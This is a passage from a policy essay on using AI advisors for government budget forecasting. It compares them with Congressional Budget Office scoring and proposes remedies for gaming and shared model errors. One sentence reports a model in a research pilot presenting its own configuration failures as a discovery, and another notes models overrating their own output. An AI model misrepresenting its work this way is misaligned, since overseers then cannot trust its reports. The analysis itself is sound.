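In the model, the distortion is most harmful when people's preferences and beliefs diverge, as they would for a minister who wants the reform but suspects it won't save much. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers could measure how much an AI responds to the facts by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. AlgorithmWatch's emails changed several things at once, so running this test on prompts from real officials would be a clear improvement.

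### Forecasting, proposing and drafting in one conversation

CBO sometimes helps committee staff design bills, but members and their staff choose what to propose. An AI advisor can suggest five policies, estimate what each would save and write the bill in a few minutes. If officials rely on it for ideas, its weaknesses at generating them limit the options they see.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better work by humans. An official who asks an AI advisor to compare its proposal with a colleague's may therefore get a biased answer, even if the advisor forecasts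 elections or inflation accurately.

An earlier round suggests that models have more trouble with details than with broad ideas. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A similar mistake in a cost estimate could make a good policy look useless.

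Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested originality more directly. They asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This was a single comparison in a technical field, and policy options rarely have to be completely new. Most officials would be glad to hear of a measure that worked in another country, and a model trained on a wide range of text may be very good at finding one.

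### Conventions that nobody wrote down

CBO's conventions can distort bills, but critics can read those conventions. *Transparency at CBO* (CBO, 2026) lists what the agency published in 2025, including 51 data files, computer code for some of its models, and reviews of how accurate its past economic, deficit and debt projections were. Many of its cost estimates include a section on the basis of the estimate and explain differences from earlier estimates of similar provisions. However, CBO keeps its preliminary work for committees confidential, so it is most open after most of the drafting is over.

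An AI advisor also follows rules about what to count, but many of them come from its training, and nobody chose or recorded them. AlgorithmWatch found one such rule when it asked models to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, changing only the organization named as its source. One model gave the argument 0.78 when the source was an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation as an implausible source for such a view. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be strong if it persuades an opponent.

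A scorekeeper with a rule like that would have to defend it at a hearing. An official using an AI advisor would see only a plausible paragraph and a number, and could discover the rule only by running the comparison again with another source.

Other conventions come from the instructions and data that developers add. FutureSearch's paragraph is a scoring convention because it determines whether other funders' reactions count, and FutureSearch deserves credit for publishing it. The 2020 start date of Parlex's debate records is another convention, because its account of an MP's views leaves out speeches from before then. Parlex's model may also receive details of the user's role, so two officials who ask the same question can get different summaries.

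### Many users, few models

Congress already relies on one main scorekeeper, but with AI advisors a single source can now look like several. The British tools Redbox and Parlex both used OpenAI models. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to use ChatGPT, while the Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini. If officials in four departments each consult a chatbot and return with the same proposal, a minister may take this as four independent opinions. AlgorithmWatch raises this possibility based on other researchers' work, not on a documented case in government.

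Switching to another company's model may not change the advice much. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment with 36,300 invented voters during Japan's 2026 snap election. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, although several other parties held similar positions on the tested issues. Repeating the basic experiment with newer models, including one from Anthropic, gave much the same result. The party runs a free online newspaper, while major newspapers have tried to block AI companies from collecting their articles. Models often classified the party's site as independent journalism.

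That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary what the models could read. Its author also consults for Meta, which competes with all four companies. Whatever the explanation, several parties suited these voters about equally well, and models from competing companies mostly offered one. An official who sought a second opinion from another company's model could miss the same alternatives.

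Where models differ, changing supplier can change the policy advice an agency gets, even if nobody decided to change it. Carvao, Adler and colleagues warn in a commentary for Harvard's Kennedy School that an agency that switches may also change what its system detects, downplays or misses. They give no case of this happening.

A widely used model is also easy for other people to predict. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies a human expert who knows what a client's AI will recommend but not whether the client will consult it. Suppose the expert wants a minister to believe that a program will cost £100 million, and the AI's estimate is £80 million. If the expert reports £100 million, a minister who also consults the AI will average the two figures and settle on £90 million.

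An expert who knows that the minister always consults the AI can report £120 million, so that averaging it with the AI's £80 million gives the correct figure of £100 million. If there is only a one-half chance that the minister consults the AI, the expert minimizes the expected squared error by reporting £104 million. The minister then believes £104 million without the AI and £92 million with it, both of which are wrong. When the minister gives the two forecasts equal weight, the expected error is greatest if two-thirds of ministers consult the AI, and zero if all or none do. The model assumes that the minister never suspects the expert of exaggerating, which is doubtful in politics. But lobbyists can put a minister's likely question to the same chatbot before they write their own advice.

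### Asking for ways to meet a spending ceiling

Suppose an official in a transport department must cut planned day-to-day spending in 2029–30 from £10.4 billion to a ceiling of £10 billion. She asks an AI advisor for a short list of ways to do it, with an estimate for each and a draft of the best one. Suppose 20 options would work, including some that nobody in the department has thought of. The numbers in the table are invented, but the last two columns separate what researchers or officials have recorded from what the example assumes.

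| Step | Options left | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official specifies one year and one kind of spending | 14 | British ministers concentrated cuts in the year their rule covered | An advisor omits savings that come in other years |
| The advisor writes its list | 5 | Models reused existing ideas in Epoch AI's research tasks | They do the same with budget options |
| The advisor estimates each saving | 3 | One model's conditional forecasts reflected a shock, not a policy's effect | This happens with ordinary budget measures, and officials drop options because of it |
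| The official checks MPs' views | 2 | Teams working on bills use Parlex to gauge sentiment | They abandon options as a result |

The user's target rules out the first six options. Repairing bridges early, for instance, would cost money in 2029–30 and save more in the 2030s. The advisor has no reason to mention these options, because they don't answer the question. An advisor that tends to go along with its user may be especially unlikely to suggest that the ceiling itself is a mistake.

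The model's tendency to suggest familiar measures removes nine more options. It offers five: delaying a road-safety program until 2030–31, cutting grants to bus companies, raising fees for driving tests, freezing recruitment, and buying supplies jointly with local councils. If officials in other departments use the same model, they probably get similar lists.

At the next step, the official drops two options because of the forecast. The first is the recruitment freeze. Departments tend to freeze recruitment when their budgets are already out of control, so a model trained on past cases may forecast that a department with a freeze is unlikely to meet its ceiling. This is the same confusion as in the AI pause example. She also drops joint purchasing, because the advisor can't put a figure on it. She then finds that MPs have repeatedly attacked higher driving-test fees and rules those out too,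 which leaves the bus grants and the delayed program.

The delay meets the ceiling only by moving the spending into the following year, so it is gaming unless the department eventually cancels the program. The official didn't intend this. She asked for savings in one year, and the advisor gave her an option that produced them. If she now adds an idea of her own, such as closing two half-empty offices, and asks the advisor which of the three is best, its preference for its own output may lead it to rank her idea lower.

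Comparing the official's options with an ideal list of 20 may overstate the loss, because without the advisor she might have thought of only three. The product-design teams that used AI early had far more ideas than those without it. No study in government has measured whether this gain is larger than the loss. In this example, an investigator could find three of the 18 missing options in the official's records, because the advisor listed them before she rejected them. The other 15 never appeared in the conversation, so even a complete release of her prompts and the advisor's answers would not reveal them.

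## Remedies that budget offices have tried and how they transfer to AI advisors

Legislatures have responded to complaints about misleading scores by changing what forecasters count, how they report it and when the scores matter. Most of these changes have a close equivalent for AI advisors, and some would be much easier to try with software than at an office such as CBO, which has about 270 staff.

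### Counting more effects

Under dynamic scoring, official estimates include the effects on work, investment and productivity that CBO's conventional estimates leave out. Including them can change whether a policy appears to raise or lower the deficit. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Scoring*, give the example of admitting more high-skilled immigrants. A conventional estimate counts the benefits the immigrants would receive but not the taxes on their earnings, so the policy appears to increase the deficit, although it reduces the deficit once those taxes are included.

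In 2015, the House began requiring dynamic estimates for major bills on taxes or mandatory spending, mainly those with budget effects of at least 0.25 percent of GDP in a single year. It dropped the requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2023 (Lynch and Gravelle 2023, *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*). Elmendorf and colleagues examined roughly 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and early 2024, and very few reached that threshold.

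Economic growth offset 5 to 26 percent of the conventional cost of four tax bills from 2015 to 2018. Republicans had long argued for dynamic scoring because they expected results like these, but in 2025 it made their own tax bill look more expensive. The conventional estimate for the House version was $2.4 trillion before interest, while the dynamic estimate was $2.8 trillion because higher interest rates would add $441 billion to the cost of existing debt, as Fortune (2025) reported. For the final law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), CBO also expects higher interest rates to outweigh growth, adding $405 billion to deficits through 2034 while growth reduces them by $280 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*.

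Deborah Lucas, a former CBO chief economist, opposes wider use of dynamic scoring in a comment published with Elmendorf and colleagues' paper. She argues that CBO would have to take sides in disputes it now avoids, such as whether infrastructure spending makes the economy more productive, and that this could damage trust in its figures. She also reports that some budget officials worry sponsors would relabel ordinary spending as investment to get credit for future growth. She would add only direct effects to cost estimates, such as the taxes that new workers pay.

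Another commenter, G. William Hoagland, describes a new opportunity for gaming. Official estimates could count the growth from a research tax credit but not the growth from research funded directly through annual appropriations. Sponsors would then have a reason to choose the tax credit even if direct funding worked better.

Including an effect makes a forecast more accurate only if the forecaster can estimate the effect reasonably well. In an example from Elmendorf and colleagues, a policy's extra effect is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. A forecaster who ignores it has a typical error of 1.2. One who predicts −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for those four cases has a typical error of 0.6. But a forecaster who ranks the cases correctly but exaggerates the effects, predicting −3, −1, 2 and 4, has a typical error of 1.6 and would do better to ignore the effect.

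An AI advisor could estimate economic effects for every draft, which would overcome the objection that dynamic scoring takes too long. But these estimates would add errors, and a drafter who searches for the best score would tend to pick a draft whose cost is underestimated. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally costly drafts, suppose the original errors have a standard deviation of $20 billion and growth estimates add independent errors with a standard deviation of $15 billion. The combined standard deviation is $25 billion, and the cheapest-looking draft appears $81 billion cheaper than it is, instead of $65 billion. An advisor could reduce the harm by reporting growth effects separately, so that a drafter can't use a speculative gain to meet a spending ceiling.

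### Looking beyond the budget window

The Preventive Health Savings Act is meant to reduce the ten-year window's bias against late benefits by letting CBO report savings from preventive care in years 11 to 30. The House passed the bill 401–0 on November 19, 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval. Project Euthyna's *House votes 401-0 to let CBO count long-term savings* (2026) reports that Diana DeGette first introduced the idea in 2009, after the ten-year window had hindered her proposal to help people quit smoking.

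An estimate would require a joint request from the senior Republican and Democrat on a Budget Committee and their counterparts on the committee responsible for the proposal. Congress could not use the result to enforce its budget rules. DeGette's smoking program would still count as a cost in the official score, and Congress could not use its long-term savings to pay for anything else. Keeping the new estimate out of enforcement removes much of the reason to game it, but also much of its influence on what drafters propose. It might still have some influence, since Dutch parties tailor their plans to estimates that have no legal force.

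CBO told Congress that it already provides longer-term estimates when committees ask for them as a priority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A 30-Year Savings Estimate That Counts for Nothing, by Design* (2026). The article also notes that the bill would require CBO to report long-term savings from preventive care, but not the long-term costs of cutting it.

This could mislead Congress even if CBO's estimates were right on average. Suppose 100 prevention programs would each break even in years 11 to 30, and CBO's errors have a standard deviation of $20 billion. About 50 programs would appear to save money, by an average of $16 billion each. Congress would receive those 50 estimates and might never see the other 50. The bipartisan request doesn't prevent this, because CBO separates savings from losses after receiving it.

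An AI advisor should report the long-term effects of every option, including losses. An official could still give later decades less weight, since forecasts for them are less certain, but she should choose the weights before seeing which options they favor.

### Second estimates under other assumptions

CBO's second estimates of Build Back Better and the 2025 tax law showed how much the bills' scores depended on end dates and the choice of baseline. Opponents of the bills had requested both second estimates, which were less favorable. If second estimates depend on such requests, a bill without determined opponents may not get one.

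CBO's treatment of federal loans is more systematic. The law requires an official method that leaves out the cost of the risk taxpayers bear. As Lucas notes, a government loan guarantee therefore looks cheaper than the same guarantee from a private bank. CBO supplements the official figures with "fair value" estimates that include this cost. Congress is better informed as a result, but sponsors still have a reason to prefer guarantees under the official method.

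Extra estimates also give politicians more figures to choose from. Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides* observes that lawmakers can pick the conventional or the dynamic projection, whichever suits their argument.

A department could require its AI advisor to give the same few alternative estimates for every option. In the transport example, a required estimate for 2030–31 would have shown that delaying the road-safety program only postponed the spending. The department would need to set this requirement itself, because an official trying to meet a one-year ceiling has little reason to ask about the following year.

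### Ranges instead of single numbers

The Joint Committee on Taxation used to publish ranges in some of its dynamic analyses. For a 2014 tax proposal, its estimates of the effect on GDP ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 percent, depending on the models' assumptions. From 2015 it combined the models' results into a single figure. Lynch and Gravelle report that the committee weighted two models at 40 percent each and a third at 20 percent for the 2017 tax law. It published the weights but not each model's result, so readers could no longer see how much the results differed.

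Elmendorf and colleagues explain that Congress's procedures rely on single figures. That is a good reason to give the official score as a single figure, but a weaker reason to do the same for the dynamic estimates, which Congress was using only for information.

Using ranges in a rule also gives sponsors a reason to make their bills harder to forecast. Suppose Congress passed any bill whose estimated cost range extended below $100 billion. A clearly written bill with a range of $105 billion to $115 billion would fail, but a vague one with a range of $95 billion to $135 billion would pass.

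An AI advisor could instead report the probability of each outcome that matters to the decision-maker. Suppose a department has a ceiling of £10 billion and is comparing two drafts. The first has a central forecast of £9.8 billion and a standard deviation of £1.5 billion. The second has a central forecast of £10.1 billion and a standard deviation of £0.2 billion. Only the first draft's central forecast is within the ceiling, but that draft has a 21 percent chance of costing more than £11 billion, while the second has almost none. These probabilities are useful only if past forecasts show that the advisor is well calibrated.

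### Publishing models and checking past errors

If outsiders can examine a forecaster's methods, they can find mistakes and argue against bad conventions. In February 2026 CBO published code for ten models, including those for tariffs and for temporary increases in Medicare's payments to doctors. *A Good Start*, a post on libertylensecon, a blog that campaigns for more open scoring, welcomes this but objects that outsiders still can't trace an estimate from these separate models to the final score. The Joint Committee on Taxation has published descriptions of its economic models, so the post goes too far when it says the committee remains "a black box."

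The blog also recommends that scorekeepers publish everything needed to reproduce a score, as major economics journals require of researchers. Code alone wouldn't be enough because, as CBO staff like to say, analysts produce the estimates, not models. An analyst has to translate a bill into inputs for the model and judge whether the results make sense.

Published code also makes gaming easier. A lobbyist can use the Medicare model to test different payment increases and end dates without CBO knowing. But a member of Congress can also run the same tests instead of waiting weeks for an answer. There is no evidence yet on which use is more common.

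Checking past errors is harder to game, but so far CBO does it mainly for its projections of the whole budget. CBO reported that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 underestimated revenue by 6 percent and spending by 2 percent. These checks provide little evidence of how accurate its scores for individual bills are. The *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (Congress Docket, 2025), a proposed bill, would require new estimates of major laws after they pass. It went to the House Budget Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket lists no later action.

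A similar record for an AI advisor would show its errors for each type of proposal. But developers replace their models often, so by the time enough outcomes are known, the record may describe a version that nobody uses. Testing the new version on old proposals doesn't solve this if its training data includes their outcomes. An agency could keep one version in service for several years, but it would then be using an older model.

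### Rival estimators

Several organizations estimated how the 2025 tax law's effects on the economy would change its cost. The table shows the figures that the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget collected.

| Estimator | Change in the law's cost from economic effects |
|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | $2.1 trillion lower |
| Tax Foundation | $1 trillion lower |
| Tax Policy Center | $100 billion higher |
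| CBO | $125 billion higher |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | $420 billion higher, excluding interest |
| Budget Lab at Yale | $1.6 trillion higher |

Comparisons like this can expose an unusual assumption. The Tax Foundation, for instance, left out the effect of higher debt on interest rates, and the White House's figure was far from most of the others. They can also confirm a surprising result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025) estimated that economic effects would raise the bill's cost from $2.7 trillion to $3.1 trillion. CBO found a similar increase, although the two treated interest differently.

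These rival estimators have little direct effect on drafting because their figures don't count under Congress's rules. If sponsors could choose any estimator, they would pick the one with the lowest cost estimate. That estimate would be too low on average, as is the lowest score among several drafts.

Using the median, or middle estimate, would limit how much one estimator could shift the result. Suppose five estimators put a bill's cost at $90 billion, $95 billion, $100 billion, $105 billion and $110 billion. If a sponsor persuaded the estimator with the highest figure to report $40 billion instead, the average would fall from $100 billion to $86 billion, but the median would fall only to $95 billion.

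A department could easily take the median of five AI advisors' forecasts. This would protect it against one biased model, but not against a mistake that all five share. The experiments on peer review and voting advice suggest that models from different companies often make similar mistakes, so one of the five estimates should come from people or a conventional budget model.

### Testing a budget rule less often

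In Britain, small changes in the forecast led to hurried policy changes, such as those of March 2025. One proposed remedy was to publish only one forecast a year. Before the November 2025 Budget, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that this would make the public finances less transparent and allow speculation to build up for longer before each forecast. The government avoided part of this problem by keeping two forecasts a year and testing its fiscal rules against only one.

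Testing once a year instead of twice should help, but a simple calculation suggests that more headroom would help more. The calculation uses the Institute's estimate of a two-in-three chance of passing the next test with £10 billion of headroom, and assumes that changes in the forecast are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve. With £10 billion of headroom, the chance of getting through a year without new measures is about 53 percent with two tests and 62 percent with one. With £20 billion and two tests, it is about 67 percent. However, as the Institute says, more headroom requires higher taxes or lower spending.

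It is too early to tell whether annual testing has improved policy. It may move some of the gaming of the fiscal targets to the months before the test, since a chancellor has less reason to act on a bad forecast that won't be used to judge them. The Institute also suggested allowing a range around the targets, or announcing in advance which taxes or spending would change if the government was about to miss one. Both would depend on the government sticking to its plan.

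Repeated testing is a bigger risk with AI advisors because asking again takes almost no effort. The earlier bill that cost $20 billion more than the ceiling had about a 16 percent chance of passing a single test. If its sponsor can run ten independent tests and submit the best result, the chance rises to 82 percent. An agency could prevent this by setting a date for the official forecast and counting only the first run, or the average of a fixed number of runs.

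### Remedies specific to AI advisors

The remaining measures are proposals, although experiments in other settings support parts of them.

Officials could write down their options before seeing any forecasts. This order is supported by the experiment in which writers who thought for themselves first were less likely to converge on a model's suggestions. The AI could then add options, and officials would have to give a reason for dropping any from their original list. This would keep the idea of closing two half-empty offices on record even if the AI ranked it last. It wouldn't recover ideas that officials had already learned not to consider, and they could pad the list with options they never intended to choose.

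Officials can also ask the advisor for good options that score badly under the stated target. In the transport example, this might bring up the early bridge repairs that the ceiling ruled out. The request should specify another standard, such as total cost over 20 years. Otherwise the advisor might suggest options that are bad by any standard, which would only make the option the official already prefers look better. No experiment has tested whether such requests lead officials to choose differently.

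A log of every query and discarded draft would provide the evidence that is missing from studies of Congress. Even the number of drafts would help, because a minister who knew that a bill had the lowest forecast cost of 1,000 similar drafts would have a reason to distrust the forecast. But officials may need their conversations with an AI to be as confidential as committee staff's conversations with CBO. An auditor could hold the full log and publish only the number of drafts until the decision is final. Officials could still evade the log by testing drafts on a public chatbot.

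Limiting queries reduces this problem at its source but also gives up real improvements. The table uses the earlier example, in which the drafts' actual costs and the forecast errors each have a standard deviation of $20 billion. The last column shows the chance that at least one draft has a flaw that occurs in one in a thousand drafts.

| Drafts | Apparent saving of the best-looking draft | Real saving | Chance of including the flaw |
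|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $44 billion | $22 billion | 1% |
| 100 | $71 billion | $35 billion | 10% |
| 1,000 | $92 billion | $46 billion | 63% |

A limit of 10 drafts instead of 1,000 would almost eliminate the risk from the flaw but would give up $24 billion of real savings. A strict limit therefore makes the most sense when the drafts differ little in their real costs.

It would usually be better to allow a broad search and then check the chosen draft with a forecaster that took no part in the drafting. Hu and Tang's experiments are the best evidence for this, because testing the chosen instructions on new questions showed how exaggerated the reported gains were.

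The check works best if the two forecasters' errors are unrelated, because the second forecast of the chosen draft will then be right on average. In the example of 1,000 equally costly drafts, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would leave the second forecast about $32 billion too low.

The drafter also must not keep revising the bill until it passes the check, because the second forecaster's results would then guide the search too. An agency could allow one check per bill, or use a different forecaster for each revision. But even a perfect check covers only the chosen draft, so it can't reveal a better option that nobody wrote.

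### The value and cost of one trusted number

Most of these remedies weaken the authority of the single number that legislatures wanted. If each side could use its own figures, such as the White House's low estimate of the 2025 tax law's cost, a budget rule would restrain only sponsors who estimated costs honestly.

Lucas compares scores to prices because scores force Congress to choose among competing uses of limited money. She considers it invaluable that lawmakers with very different beliefs accept the same figures, and she would tolerate some known distortions to protect that agreement. Elmendorf and colleagues reply that leaving out effects everyone expects can also damage trust. Both arguments are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on the policy. For example, including the taxes new immigrants would pay in an official score is easier to defend than including a disputed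 gain in productivity.

The same authority also gives sponsors a reason to manipulate the estimate. A sponsor gains little by inflating 30-year savings that Congress can't use to enforce its rules, but could gain a great deal if those savings could pay for a new program. Congress would therefore need better safeguards against exaggerated long-term savings before it had more reason to trust them.

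A department that adopts an AI advisor faces the same choice about how much authority to give its forecasts. Officials can ignore an inconvenient forecast if it is only one opinion among several, but if it decides which proposals go ahead, they have a reason to search for drafts that exploit its errors. The department could let officials explore ideas with any advisor and give official status only to a separate forecast of the final draft. That would make exploration less risky, but officials would still learn what the official forecaster counts and write their proposals accordingly.
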